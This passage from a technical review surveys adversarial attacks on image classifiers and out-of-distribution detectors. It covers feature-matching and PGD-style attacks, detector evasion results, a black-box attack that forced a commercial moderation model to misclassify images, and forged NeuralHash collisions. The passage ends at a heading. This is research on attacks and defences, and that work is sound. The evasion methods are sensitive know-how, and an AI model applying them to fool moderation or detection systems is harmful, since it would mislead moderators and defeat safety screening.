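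Sabour and colleagues also found no simple relationship between the number of features and the quality of the match. They attacked several layers of CaffeNet, whose input has 154,587 numbers, and measured how much of the original distance between source and guide remained. With an L∞ limit of 25 on the 0–255 scale, the results for three layers were:

| Layer | Numbers in the layer | Distance remaining |
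|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 186,624 | 45% |
| Second normalisation | 43,264 | 45% |
| Seventh, fully connected | 4,096 | 5% |

The second convolution has more values than the image, yet the attack removed over half of the distance. Reducing the number of values to 43,264 made no difference. The closest match was in the smallest layer, but that layer is also the deepest of the three, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and depth.

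Training does not seem to cause the weakness either. With a limit of 10, the attack on the seventh layer left 12% of the distance in both the trained network and a network with random orthonormal weights, whose directions are at right angles. Compression makes exact matches possible, but whether an attacker can reach one depends on how sensitive the encoder is to small changes.

### The ImageNet experiments

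Liang and colleagues tested the attack on two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 (which has 1,024 features), using 1,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. They started from three out-of-distribution images: a chest X-ray, a lung CT scan and random noise. For each network and starting image, they made 1,000 altered images, one to match each photograph, and ran the attack for 10,000 steps.

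The feature error is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries of the two feature vectors, divided by the largest entry in the photograph's vector. For both networks and all three starts, most errors were below 0.1%. If the largest entry is 4, an error below 0.1% means an average difference below 0.004. The error is larger relative to a typical entry, which is smaller than the largest one, but the match is still close.

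They then tried to separate the altered images from the photographs with the softmax baseline. Its AUROC was:

| Start | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.643 | 0.638 |
| Lung CT | 0.633 | 0.651 |

Liang and colleagues describe all of these AUROCs as close to 0.5. That is accurate for noise, but with 1,000 images in each group, chance would typically move the AUROC by only about 0.01, so the detector kept some real ability to recognise the altered scans, though far too little to be useful.

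The radius may explain the difference. The attack could change the scans by an L2 distance of up to 5, but it could change the noise by up to 20 on ResNet-18 and 30 on DenseNet-121. Nobody tested the scans with a larger radius. Each kind of scan was also tested with only one starting image, so the results do not show how much the outcome depends on which X-ray or CT scan is used.

The attack produced similar matches on networks with narrower tasks. One network classified retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. For this network, the attack started from an OOD image, an ordinary photograph of the back of an eye, chosen because a clinic might need both kinds of image. Another network classified traffic signs with over 99% accuracy. Starting from random noise, the attack made a match for each of the 12,630 signs in the test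 set, and most feature errors were again below 0.1%.

### How large the changes were

An L2 radius is hard to picture, because its effect on each pixel depends on the size of the image. If an attacker spreads a change of length ε evenly over n input numbers, each one changes by ε/√n. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the radii convert as follows:

| Input | L2 radius | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|
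| X-ray or CT, 224 × 224 | 5 | 3/255 |
| Noise, 224 × 224, ResNet-18 | 20 | 13/255 |
| Noise, 224 × 224, DenseNet-121 | 30 | 20/255 |
| Face-model tests, 64 × 64 | 10 | 23/255 |
| CIFAR-10 tests, 32 × 32 | 10 | 46/255 |

The changes to the scans were therefore small even by the standards of perturbation attacks. The CIFAR-10 radius was 20 times the usual L2 radius of 0.5, and a person would easily see a change that large in a photograph. The change is much harder to notice when the starting image is random noise, and the attacker has no object to preserve. But a radius this large also lets the attack add more new content to the image.

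### Other detectors and the Glow model

The function f in the algorithm can be an encoder or anything else with a usable gradient, including a network's logits or a detector's final score. Liang and colleagues used other choices of f to attack several more detectors. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that start from random noise and use an L2 radius of 10.

| Detector | Basis of its score | What the attack matched | AUROC |
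|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Softmax confidence, after rescaling the logits and slightly adjusting the input | Logits | 0.500 |
| Outlier Exposure | Logits of a network that also trained on known outliers | Logits | 0.500 |
| Ensemble of six adversarially trained networks | Uncertainty of their average prediction | All six sets of logits | 0.500 |
| Confidence-calibrated classifier | Softmax confidence, after training with generated outliers | Features | 0.576 |
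| Mahalanobis, several layers | Distance from the training features | Features | 0.467 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | Distance from the training features | Score | 0.500 |
| Gram | Relationships between features in each layer | Score | 0.500 |

Matching the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network, or a detector's single score, leaves far more freedom than matching 512 features. An attack on the score requires knowledge of the detector, whereas an input with matching features can fool any detector that uses only those features.

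The standard definition of the problem now includes attacks on the detector's score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) defines an adversarial OOD input as one whose perturbation raises this score, where a high score means in-distribution. Liang and colleagues instead tried to match the score of a particular genuine image, so that adversarial and genuine scores would have the same distribution.

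Feature matching can also overshoot. The Mahalanobis detector has an optional step that slightly adjusts each input before scoring it. With that step, the AUROC after feature matching fell from 0.467 to 0.179, so the detector usually scored the altered noise as more typical of CIFAR-10 than real CIFAR-10 images. A detector that also rejected suspiciously typical inputs might catch much of this noise.

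Glow, a generative model, converts an image into a list of the same length without compressing it, and uses that list to calculate how likely the image is. The conversion is exactly reversible. Glow's usual OOD score is the negative log-likelihood, which is high for images that are unlikely under the model. Liang and colleagues trained Glow on faces and started the attack from a colour spiral. They set f to the negative log-likelihood and produced spirals whose scores had almost the same distribution as those of 160 real faces. Correcting the score for image complexity did not help, and the AUROC was again 0.500.

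They attribute this weakness to gaps in Glow's internal space that contain no training images, where an OOD image can lie close to a genuine one. A simpler explanation is that the attack only had to match Glow's score, which is a single number, while Glow's internal representation has as many numbers as the image. The result shows that a detector can fail without a compressed encoder, so it gives little support to the view that compression causes the failure.

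Later attacks evaded newer detectors. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* describes perturbed OOD inputs that a 2021 detector could not distinguish from in-distribution ones.

### Where matching was not enough

The attack could not break Certified Certain Uncertainty, a detector that models the input space directly instead of relying on features. Liang and colleagues also argue that feature matching cannot fool a detector based on an autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and the detector flags the image as OOD if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

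If an X-ray has the same compressed features as a photograph, the autoencoder will reconstruct the photograph, which looks nothing like the X-ray, and this mismatch helps expose the attack. In the worked example, an autoencoder that reconstructs x_in well would turn the feature 1.0 into roughly (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), so the reconstruction error for the altered input (0.25, 0.75, 0.9) would be about 1.16.

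That argument covers only an attacker who matches the compressed features. An attacker who knew about the detector could instead set f to the reconstruction error and try to lower it, as Liang and colleagues did with other scores. They did not test reconstruction error, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) showed that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data. An attacker who found such an input would not need to match the features of a genuine image.

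The most revealing failure involved the joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. JEM is a classifier that also uses its logits to estimate how likely an input is:

log p(x) = log(sum over classes of e raised to the logit) − a constant

Part of its training resembles an attack. Training starts with random noise and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises this estimate, adding a little fresh noise at each step. It then adjusts the weights to lower the estimate for the resulting images and raise it for real ones.

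When Liang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 version of JEM from random noise, many of the results looked like CIFAR-10 images. These results matched the logits but were no longer OOD. The radius of 10 was large enough to allow this. An image of uniform random noise is typically about 21 from a CIFAR-10 picture in L2 distance, so the attack could cover almost half the distance, and a blend of nearly equal parts picture and noise can still be easy to recognise.

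They switched to a colour spiral as the starting image, which produced strange images with parts of objects stuck together and twisted. The images belonged to none of the ten classes, but JEM's likelihood score separated them from genuine images with an AUROC of only 0.559. The attack on JEM therefore worked only after a person had looked at the first results and chosen a different starting image.

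Grathwohl and colleagues had seen something similar when they altered noise until different networks classified it as a car with over 90% confidence. The result was still unstructured noise for an ordinary classifier, but it had some structure for an adversarially trained one and contained recognisable parts of cars for JEM. Engstrom and colleagues instead altered noise to match the features of a target photograph. On their adversarially trained network, the resulting images resembled the target, even when it came from a class outside the training data. When they kept the result close to a starting photograph, the features no longer matched well, but some visible traits of the target still appeared.

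With normally trained networks, noise can stay unrecognisable to people even when no clip limits how far it moves from its starting point. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) changed noise, without such a limit, to match a natural image's activations. They accepted a result only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of images and the network gave the result the same class as the natural image. For all ten standard vision networks in their main tests, people's recognition of the results fell to near chance when the match was at a late layer. Adversarial training made the results easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images.

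*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer matches for single networks are unrecognisable, but found that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking images. The outcome therefore depends on the target encoder as well as the radius. Liang and colleagues inspected the altered noise from their ImageNet tests by eye and reported that it was not recognisable to people.

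## Two different attacks, or one attack with different settings

Liang and colleagues modelled their algorithm on PGD, yet they describe OOD attacks and adversarial attacks as "completely different things". A year earlier, in *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) had run PGD on images from outside the training distribution and treated the results as adversarial examples with an unusual starting point. The disagreement matters for defenders because one defence might be enough if the two are the same attack.

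### The case for two attacks

Liang and colleagues start their argument from the correct output for each input. A photograph of a panda with a little noise added still shows a panda, so a classifier should give it the same label as before. A chest X-ray has no correct label in an ImageNet classifier, with or without noise, so any label the classifier gives is meaningless and the system should reject the image.

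An attacker who starts from an OOD input also has more freedom, because the result can be anything that doesn't look in-distribution, even random noise. An attacker who perturbs an image of a panda has to keep the perturbation small enough that the panda stays recognisable.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar distinction, calling attacks on OOD detectors "very different" from attacks on classifiers. By its definition, an in-distribution image with a small perturbation should still count as in-distribution, so a detector that accepts the perturbed panda is right even if the classifier mislabels it.

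A defence against perturbations also has to cover far fewer inputs than a defence against OOD inputs, because it covers only images close to the data. With an L∞ radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 of its 256 possible values. The images within that radius of any of the 50,000 training images make up less than 1 in 10^3,613 of all possible images, and almost all the rest are OOD. Liang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is feasible, but that nobody could collect and label enough OOD images to train a classifier to separate them from in-distribution ones.

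Adversarial training is hard to extend to OOD inputs because it is unclear where a defender should start the search. The number of OOD images does not explain the difficulty by itself, since the shell around a single image can already contain about 10^3,780 images, too many for any training set to cover. Adversarial training works because PGD finds images on which the model does badly, and training on those also improves the model on nearby images. A defender could run the same kind of search from OOD inputs. However, new in-distribution images resemble the training images, so training against attacks on the training images helps defend against attacks on new ones. No collection of OOD images represents all the others in that way.

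Testing has the same problem. A random sample of in-distribution images gives a fair estimate of accuracy on the rest. For OOD inputs, researchers commonly train on Fashion-MNIST and test on handwritten digits and characters. Liang and colleagues point out that a good result on such a test cannot show that a detector catches, say, 90% of all OOD inputs.

Results from Sehwag's own group support them. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) set six detectors to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on unaltered images from other sources. The Mahalanobis detector missed 7.3% of ImageNet pictures and 10.8% of those from VOC12, another collection of everyday photographs, but 76.5% of a set of random photographs from the internet. An autoencoder detector caught every handwritten digit but missed 93.6% of the internet photographs, a weakness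 that testing only on digits would not have revealed.

### The case for one attack

Sehwag and colleagues make OOD adversarial examples with ordinary targeted PGD. The PGD update does not depend on where the starting image came from. Any method that builds adversarial examples from ordinary photographs can also start from noise or a company logo.

An attacker perturbs an OOD image, which the classifier cannot label correctly anyway, to control the predicted class and raise the confidence. On unaltered OOD images, the confidence is often low enough for a detector to notice. In one set of examples from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack raised the average confidence on OOD images from 0.53 to 1.00, and the classifier labeled every attacked image a cat.

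The study used 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The OOD images for each training dataset came from five sources: the other two datasets, VOC12, 10,000 photographs from the internet and 10,000 images of random Gaussian noise. In most tests, the attacker had white-box access and an L∞ limit. Against normally trained classifiers, the attack reached its target almost every time, whether it started from an in-distribution or an OOD image.

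### Getting past OOD detectors

Sehwag and colleagues tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, ODIN and the confidence-calibrated classifier. They set both to accept 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images. The detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered OOD inputs. After the attack, they missed the following shares, with the radius on the 0–255 scale:

| OOD source | ODIN, radius 8 | ODIN, radius 16 | Calibrated, radius 8 | Calibrated, radius 16 |
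|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The attack was optimized only to produce the target label, not to evade the detectors. It evaded them anyway because both treat low confidence as the sign of an OOD input, and a targeted attack normally raises confidence.

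The table's results, including ODIN's success against noise, come from a DenseNet classifier. When the researchers used a Wide ResNet instead, ODIN missed nearly all of the perturbed noise.

The calibrated classifier is probably less robust than its results indicate. Its miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could turn any image into a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the search's failure is a sign of masked gradients, as they also suspected.

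In their later study, Song and colleagues attacked the label and the detector together. They ran PGD on a single loss:

λ · (the detector's distance score) + (cross-entropy loss for the target class)

The constant λ sets how much weight the attack gives to the detector. At a radius of 8, every perturbed digit and photograph got past ODIN and received the target label. Against the Mahalanobis detector, the share was 87–97%, depending on the source. The attack never succeeded with noise against either the Mahalanobis or the autoencoder detector, or with digits against the autoencoder.

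### Getting past robust training

The starting image had the largest effect on networks with some protection against perturbations. Sehwag and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks and networks trained with a certified method. The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen target class. The in-distribution images are MNIST digits for the MNIST networks and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 networks.

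| Starting images | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 72.1% | 44.9% | 23.4% |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 68.7% | 54.9% | 26.4% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 58.4% | 46.3% | 19.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 79.0% | 87.9% | 29.1% |

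The radius was 0.3 for the adversarially trained MNIST network and 0.1 for the certified one, both on the 0–1 scale. It was 8 on the 0–255 scale for both CIFAR-10 networks.

According to the paper's summary, OOD adversarial examples can be up to four times as successful as in-distribution ones. That figure comes from the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where attacks succeeded 87.9% of the time starting from noise and 22.9% starting from CIFAR-10 images. The gap on MNIST is much wider, with 1.5% success for in-distribution inputs and at least 95% for OOD ones. The certified MNIST network was also easy to attack starting from non-MNIST images, which its guarantee did not cover. The certified CIFAR-10 network is a weaker example because it was trained with a radius of 2 but attacked with a radius of 8.

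The fourfold gap also depends on which class the attacker targets. When the target was the class the network considered least likely, success on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell to 7.1% for noise and 5.1% for in-distribution images, which removed most of the advantage of starting from noise. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, attacks from OOD sources still succeeded 92–100% of the time, compared with 0% for attacks from digits.

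Sehwag and colleagues attribute the gap to training, which uses only in-distribution images and teaches the network to resist changes to them. Starting confidence may also contribute. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 93% confidence on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 52% on noise, so an attack that starts from noise has less confidence to overcome. MNIST digits don't completely fit this pattern, because the network was less confident on them than on CIFAR-10 images, yet they were the hardest to push into a chosen class.

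An OOD start can even make an attack less likely to succeed. MagNet, a defence against adversarial examples, compares each image with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. On an MNIST classifier with this defence, attacks starting from digits succeeded 32.3% of the time, while attacks starting from any other source of images succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. The autoencoder reconstructed the OOD images so badly that the difference was around ten times MagNet's threshold, and a small perturbation could not bring it below the threshold.

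### A moderation service and traffic signs

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content moderation model, which sorts images into five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. They had no access to its weights, so they estimated gradients from its scores. They started from ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of noise, all of which the model had classified as safe. The attack made the model misclassify all 30 images as each of the four other classes, with about 3,000 queries on average and an average confidence of 0.7. Someone could flood a company's human moderators with such harmless images.

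For the traffic sign test, they perturbed company logos and made-up signs until a classifier took them for real traffic signs. During the attack, they varied the lighting, angle and size at random so that the altered images would still fool the classifier when printed. When they printed the made-up signs, the classifier gave 95.2% of them the intended label under a range of conditions. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images was 98.5%.

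The two tests differ in whether the input has a correct label. A logo is not a traffic sign, so a sign recogniser should reject it. A handwritten digit does have a correct label in Clarifai's moderation service, because it is safe to look at. The attack on that service changed a right answer into a wrong one, as PGD does to an image of a panda. Whether an input has a correct label therefore depends on the system's task as well as its training data.

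### Separating the start from the objective

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs, separates two kinds of departure from the training data. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model has never seen. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but the image has changed, for example by a change of style or an adversarial perturbation. The survey's diagram puts the two shifts on separate axes, with "adversarial OOD" where they meet.

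This separates the starting input from the perturbation, but an attacker also chooses what the perturbation should achieve. The objective can be a label or a feature vector, and either works with any starting input:

| Starting input | Objective: a label | Objective: a feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Mądry and colleagues: a photograph gets a wrong label | Sabour and colleagues: a photograph gets the features of another photograph |
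| Out-of-distribution | Sehwag and colleagues: noise or an unrelated picture gets a chosen label | Liang and colleagues: an X-ray gets the features of a photograph |

Liang and colleagues contrast their attack with PGD, which is in the opposite corner of this table. The two attacks differ in both the start and the objective, and the phrase "completely different" does not separate these differences.

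Their main arguments concern only the input an attack starts from. Sabour and colleagues start from photographs and match features, and the altered photographs keep their original correct labels. The attack in Sehwag's study starts from noise and aims for a particular label, but the perturbed noise has no correct label. Allowing OOD starts also enlarges the space to defend and rules out a representative test set, whatever the attacker then does with those inputs.

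The objective matters because it determines which detectors the attack defeats. Suppose a network has two features, z₁, which it uses as the logit for cat, and z₂, which it uses as the logit for dog. Real cat photographs have features close to (4, 0). An attacker who only wants the cat label might alter an OOD image until its features are (9, 1). The network then classifies it as a cat with probability 0.9997, but its features are about 5.1 from those of any real cat, and a detector that measures this distance will reject it. An attacker who matches the features of real cats stops at (4, 0). The probability of cat is lower, at 0.98, but every detector that uses only the features will accept the image.

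An input whose features exactly match a target's also gets the target's label, but an input can get that label and still have abnormal features. Matching features is usually harder because the attack must satisfy more conditions.

Some objectives fall between these extremes. The combined loss from Song and colleagues rewards inputs that get a given label and a low detector score. A system that Apple announced in 2021 gave attackers another intermediate target, a 96-bit string.

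### Image hashes with the wrong match

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material before a user's device uploaded them to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash function, which turns an image into a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. The device would compare each photograph's code with those in a database of illegal images.

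*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeuralHash works. An encoder reduces the image to 128 features, and a fixed matrix combines these into 96 numbers. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0. If the first three numbers were 0.3, −1.2 and 0.05, the code would begin 101. To forge a match, an attacker needs all 96 signs to agree with those of the target image, but the sizes of the numbers can differ.

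On 18 August, a developer published a version of NeuralHash extracted from Apple's software. Vice's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech* reported that within hours someone claimed to have made a collision, two different images with the same code. The blog Educated Guesswork credits the pair to Cory Cornelius. According to Roboflow, a computer vision company, one image was artificial and the other real, and CLIP, a different network, could tell them apart. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's reply that the published version was not the one it would use to detect abuse material.

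Struppek and colleagues then tested collisions on a large scale, using 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the secret database. They tried to give each of 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs the database code that already shared the most bits with its own. The loss added up how far each of the 96 numbers lay on the wrong side of zero, so a number at −0.4 that should have been positive added 0.4. A second term penalised visible changes, measured by structural similarity.

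The attack succeeded on 90.8% of the photographs, after about 1,190 steps on average. It clipped pixel values only to the valid range. On average, the overall change to a photograph was equivalent to changing every value by about 4 on the 0–255 scale, and the largest change to any one value was about 40. Some images had conspicuous patches of colour, but in many the changes were hard to notice. In one example, a photograph of a protest march received the same code as an unrelated image.

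Changing an image's code was much easier than producing a collision. Only one bit has to change, and Struppek and colleagues succeeded on every photograph, in about five steps on average. The average L2 change was 0.72, compared with 20.8 for a collision. Educated Guesswork calls the two threats evasion, which hides illegal images, and forgery, which makes harmless ones look illegal. It described the first collision as unsurprising and said it did not really change the situation.

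NeuralHash collisions belong in the feature-matching column of the table. Their row is harder to determine because Apple has not disclosed the training data. The system was built to process ordinary photographs, so the attack on ImageNet pictures most resembles the one from Sabour and colleagues. But NeuralHash has no class labels and cannot reject an unfamiliar image. It should give the protest photograph a code that does not match the database, and it should do the same for an X-ray or noise.

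Some NeuralHash collisions need no perturbation. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) notes that people had found colliding pairs among unaltered public images in 2021. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later searched images of human faces in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They found several collisions after about 2^16 (65,536) images, whereas finding one would take about 2^48 (280 trillion) if every hash were equally likely.

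### A search with no fixed starting image

All the attacks in the table start from a particular image and keep the result close to it. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, removed that restriction with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They used one GAN to produce human faces and another to produce cartoon faces, then fed the pictures to classifiers of CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs, which have no class for faces.

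The attack starts from a random list of numbers, generates a face from it with the GAN and computes the classifier's loss for the target class. It then follows the gradient back through the classifier and the GAN to the list, changes the numbers slightly and generates a new face. It repeats this until the classifier gives the target label. The final picture can be anything the GAN can produce, however far it is from the first one. The GAN takes the place of the clip in PGD because it tends to keep the result looking like a face, but this isn't guaranteed, since the attack can push the numbers outside the range that normally gives good pictures.

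Hu and Pang say their attack's mechanism is "totally different" from that of adversarial examples because their attack adds no perturbation to an image. They regard the attack in Sehwag's study as equivalent to PGD. Liang and colleagues classify attacks differently, counting a perturbed X-ray as the result of a new kind of attack.

The GAN attack reached its target in 97–100% of attempts when it had full access to an undefended classifier. PGD, starting from real face images and limited to a radius of 8/255, succeeded in 96–100% of attempts against the same type of network. The difference was larger when the attacker could see only the classifier's outputs. On traffic signs, the GAN attack succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 27% for the best of four perturbation attacks. That comparison favours the GAN attack because its images could change without limit, while the other attacks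 had to stay within 8/255.

Hu and Pang tested how the attack's objective matters by comparing loss functions in attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers protected by three OOD detectors, using the same face GAN each time. The cross-entropy loss targeted only the label, while the squared-difference loss targeted all of the classifier's outputs for a genuine image of the target class. An attempt counted as a success only if the image passed the detector and received the target label.

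| Detector | Cross-entropy for the label | Squared difference from a genuine image's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 75% | 96% |
| Outlier Exposure | 37% | 27% |
| ATOM | 16% | 86% |

ATOM is a detector trained on perturbed OOD images, and its classifier has an extra output for OOD inputs. A genuine image scores low on that output, so an attacker who copies all of a genuine image's outputs targets both the label and the detector. Against Outlier Exposure, copying the squared outputs did worse, although a version using absolute differences succeeded 55% of the time. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts, but the change for ATOM is far too large to be chance. The choice of objective can therefore determine whether an attack works, even when the images come from the same source.

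### What a robust system should do

Both kinds of attack use the same search. Liang and colleagues concede that they "may use similar optimization techniques", and a programmer could move between the four cells of the table by changing the starting image and the loss. Sehwag and colleagues are right in this respect, so improvements to PGD, such as better step sizes, should also improve attacks that start from OOD inputs.

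Their own study also shows a limit to the similarity. They report accuracy only for in-distribution images, because OOD images have no correct labels to compare with. For the same reason, they could use only targeted attacks. Hu and Pang also used only targeted attacks, reasoning that any OOD image is already a successful untargeted attack. Robust accuracy, the standard measure for PGD, therefore has no direct equivalent for inputs that the system should reject.

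The goal of a defence also changes. A classifier resists perturbations if its answer stays the same throughout the allowed region. When it labels a panda correctly, this is what the defender wants. But suppose it labels a chest X-ray as a jellyfish with 95% confidence, and no perturbation in the allowed region changes that answer. The classifier then resists perturbations but gives the wrong response throughout the region.

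## The view that the attacks expose opposite errors

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives a general account of adversarial attacks based on two opposite errors. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, as when it gives a slightly altered panda a new label. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes, as when it calls a chest X-ray a jellyfish, whatever small change an attacker makes. On this view, PGD searches for errors of sensitivity, while an attack that gives two very different images the same features searches for errors of invariance.

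### The definitions

The correct answer comes from an oracle, which in practice is a person. Let D(x) be the classifier's label for an input x and o(x) the oracle's label. An attacker who turns a reference input x into x* can produce two kinds of error:

- A perturbation-based adversarial example has D(x*) ≠ D(x), although o(x*) = o(x).
- An invariance-based adversarial example has D(x*) = D(x), although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

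The definition of an invariance-based example can require equal logits or equal features instead of equal labels. Requiring equal features is strictest, because inputs with equal features also have equal logits and equal labels.

Neither definition limits the size of the change. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that without a limit, both definitions can pick out the same input x*, reached from different reference inputs. Two classes on a plane are enough to show this. Suppose that the true class is A when x₁ is positive and B when it is negative. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, and the classifier has learned to use x₂ alone. It makes no mistakes on data of this kind, but it gets the point (1, −1) wrong:

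| Point | True class | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | A |
| (−1, −1) | B | B |
| (1, −1) | A | B |

Two attackers can reach the same input, (1, −1). One starts from (1, 1) and lowers x₂. The true class stays A but the classifier's answer changes to B, so the classifier looks too sensitive to x₂. The other starts from (−1, −1) and raises x₁. The true class changes to A but the classifier's answer stays B, so the classifier looks too invariant to x₁.

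A limit on perturbation size can separate the two descriptions. The classifier also misclassifies the point (1, −0.1), which is 1.1 from (1, 1) but about 2.2 from (−1, −1). With an L2 radius of 1.5, only an attacker starting from (1, 1) can reach it.

The attack from Sabour's group gives one photograph, the source, the features of another, the guide. How the attack is classified depends on which of the two the altered photograph is compared with. The 2018 paper treats it as equivalent to an invariance attack, because the altered photograph shares its features with the guide. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) counts it as a perturbation attack, because a small change to the source greatly alters its features. Both classifications are correct, so the view describes two ways of comparing inputs, and a single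 attacked image can be an example of both errors.

### Type I and Type II attacks

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) draws the same distinction in statistical terms. If the class of interest is the digit 3, a Type II error is rejecting a real 3, and a Type I error is accepting something that is not a 3. PGD and similar methods are Type II attacks. A Type I attack changes the 3 into an 8 while the classifier still classifies it as a 3.

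In their account, a Type II attack exploits an unnecessary feature, one that the classifier uses and a person does not, like x₂ in the example above. A Type I attack exploits a missing feature, one that a person uses and the classifier ignores, like x₁.

Adding faint noise cannot produce a Type I example, because a person has to see a different object in the changed image. Tang and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder and changed the image's compressed form step by step. One part of the loss pushes the reconstructed image towards a new class, as judged by a classifier attached to the autoencoder, and another part keeps the attacked network's label the same. In one run, a 4 became a 5 that the attacked network still labelled as a 4 with 99.41% confidence.

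Their main test used FaceNet, a face recognition network that treats two photographs as showing the same person if the distance between their feature vectors is below a threshold. They altered 1,000 photographs of celebrities to change each person's apparent gender. An attack succeeded if FaceNet still matched the altered image to the original and people judged that it showed a real face of a different gender. With thirty annotators, the average success rate was 69.8%.

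Defenses designed for perturbation attacks did little against Type I images. Feature squeezing is a detector that compares a network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. At its most lenient setting, it flagged 5.0% of clean digits, 7.6% of Type I digits and 73–90% of the digits from four perturbation attacks. Retraining FaceNet on PGD images gave it 100% accuracy on other PGD images but only 14.0% on Type I images. Retraining on Type I images raised that figure to 55.4%. All these test images came from attacks on the original FaceNet, so the retrained network may still be vulnerable to new PGD attacks.

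### Swapping the part that a classifier ignores

An ordinary encoder discards information, which makes it hard to see what the classifier has ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards nothing. Like Glow, it turns an image into as many numbers as the image contains, and it can be run backwards to recover the image. The classifier uses a few of these numbers as logits and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so unusually poor accuracy does not explain its weaknesses.

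The attack takes the logits from one image, P, and the ignored numbers from another, Q, and runs the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(logits of P, ignored numbers of Q)

The new image has exactly the same logits as P, and finding it requires running F backwards once instead of taking thousands of gradient steps. For example, suppose each image has two pixels and F returns the pixels' sum and difference, with the sum as the only logit. F maps P = (0.9, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.8) and Q = (0.2, 0.6) to (0.8, −0.4). Combining P's sum with Q's difference, which the classifier ignores, gives (1.0, −0.4), and running F backwards on this gives the image (0.3, 0.7). This image is close to Q, but the classifier cannot distinguish it from P.

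They first tried the swap on an artificial task: classifying points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The points had 100 coordinates, and the spheres had radii of 1 and 10. After training on 500,000 points, the classifier was right on all 100,000 test points. But the swap revealed directions in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. A second classifier, trained on the ignored numbers, did not fail in those directions, so the network had computed the missing information but left it out of the logits.

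On MNIST and ImageNet, the swapped images looked like Q, the source of the ignored numbers. On ImageNet, an image could therefore show one object while the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as a photograph of a different object.

To check that invertible networks were not a special case, Jacobsen and colleagues also used gradients to attack an ordinary ResNet-152. They started from various images and took 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between each image's logits and those of a chosen image, with no limit on how much the image could change. This produced the same kind of failure. The attack resembles the feature-matching attack without its clip, but matches 1,000 logits instead of the features. For ImageNet, they showed example images, including a randomly chosen batch, but did not measure how often people would agree that the class had changed.

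### Why cross-entropy gets the blame

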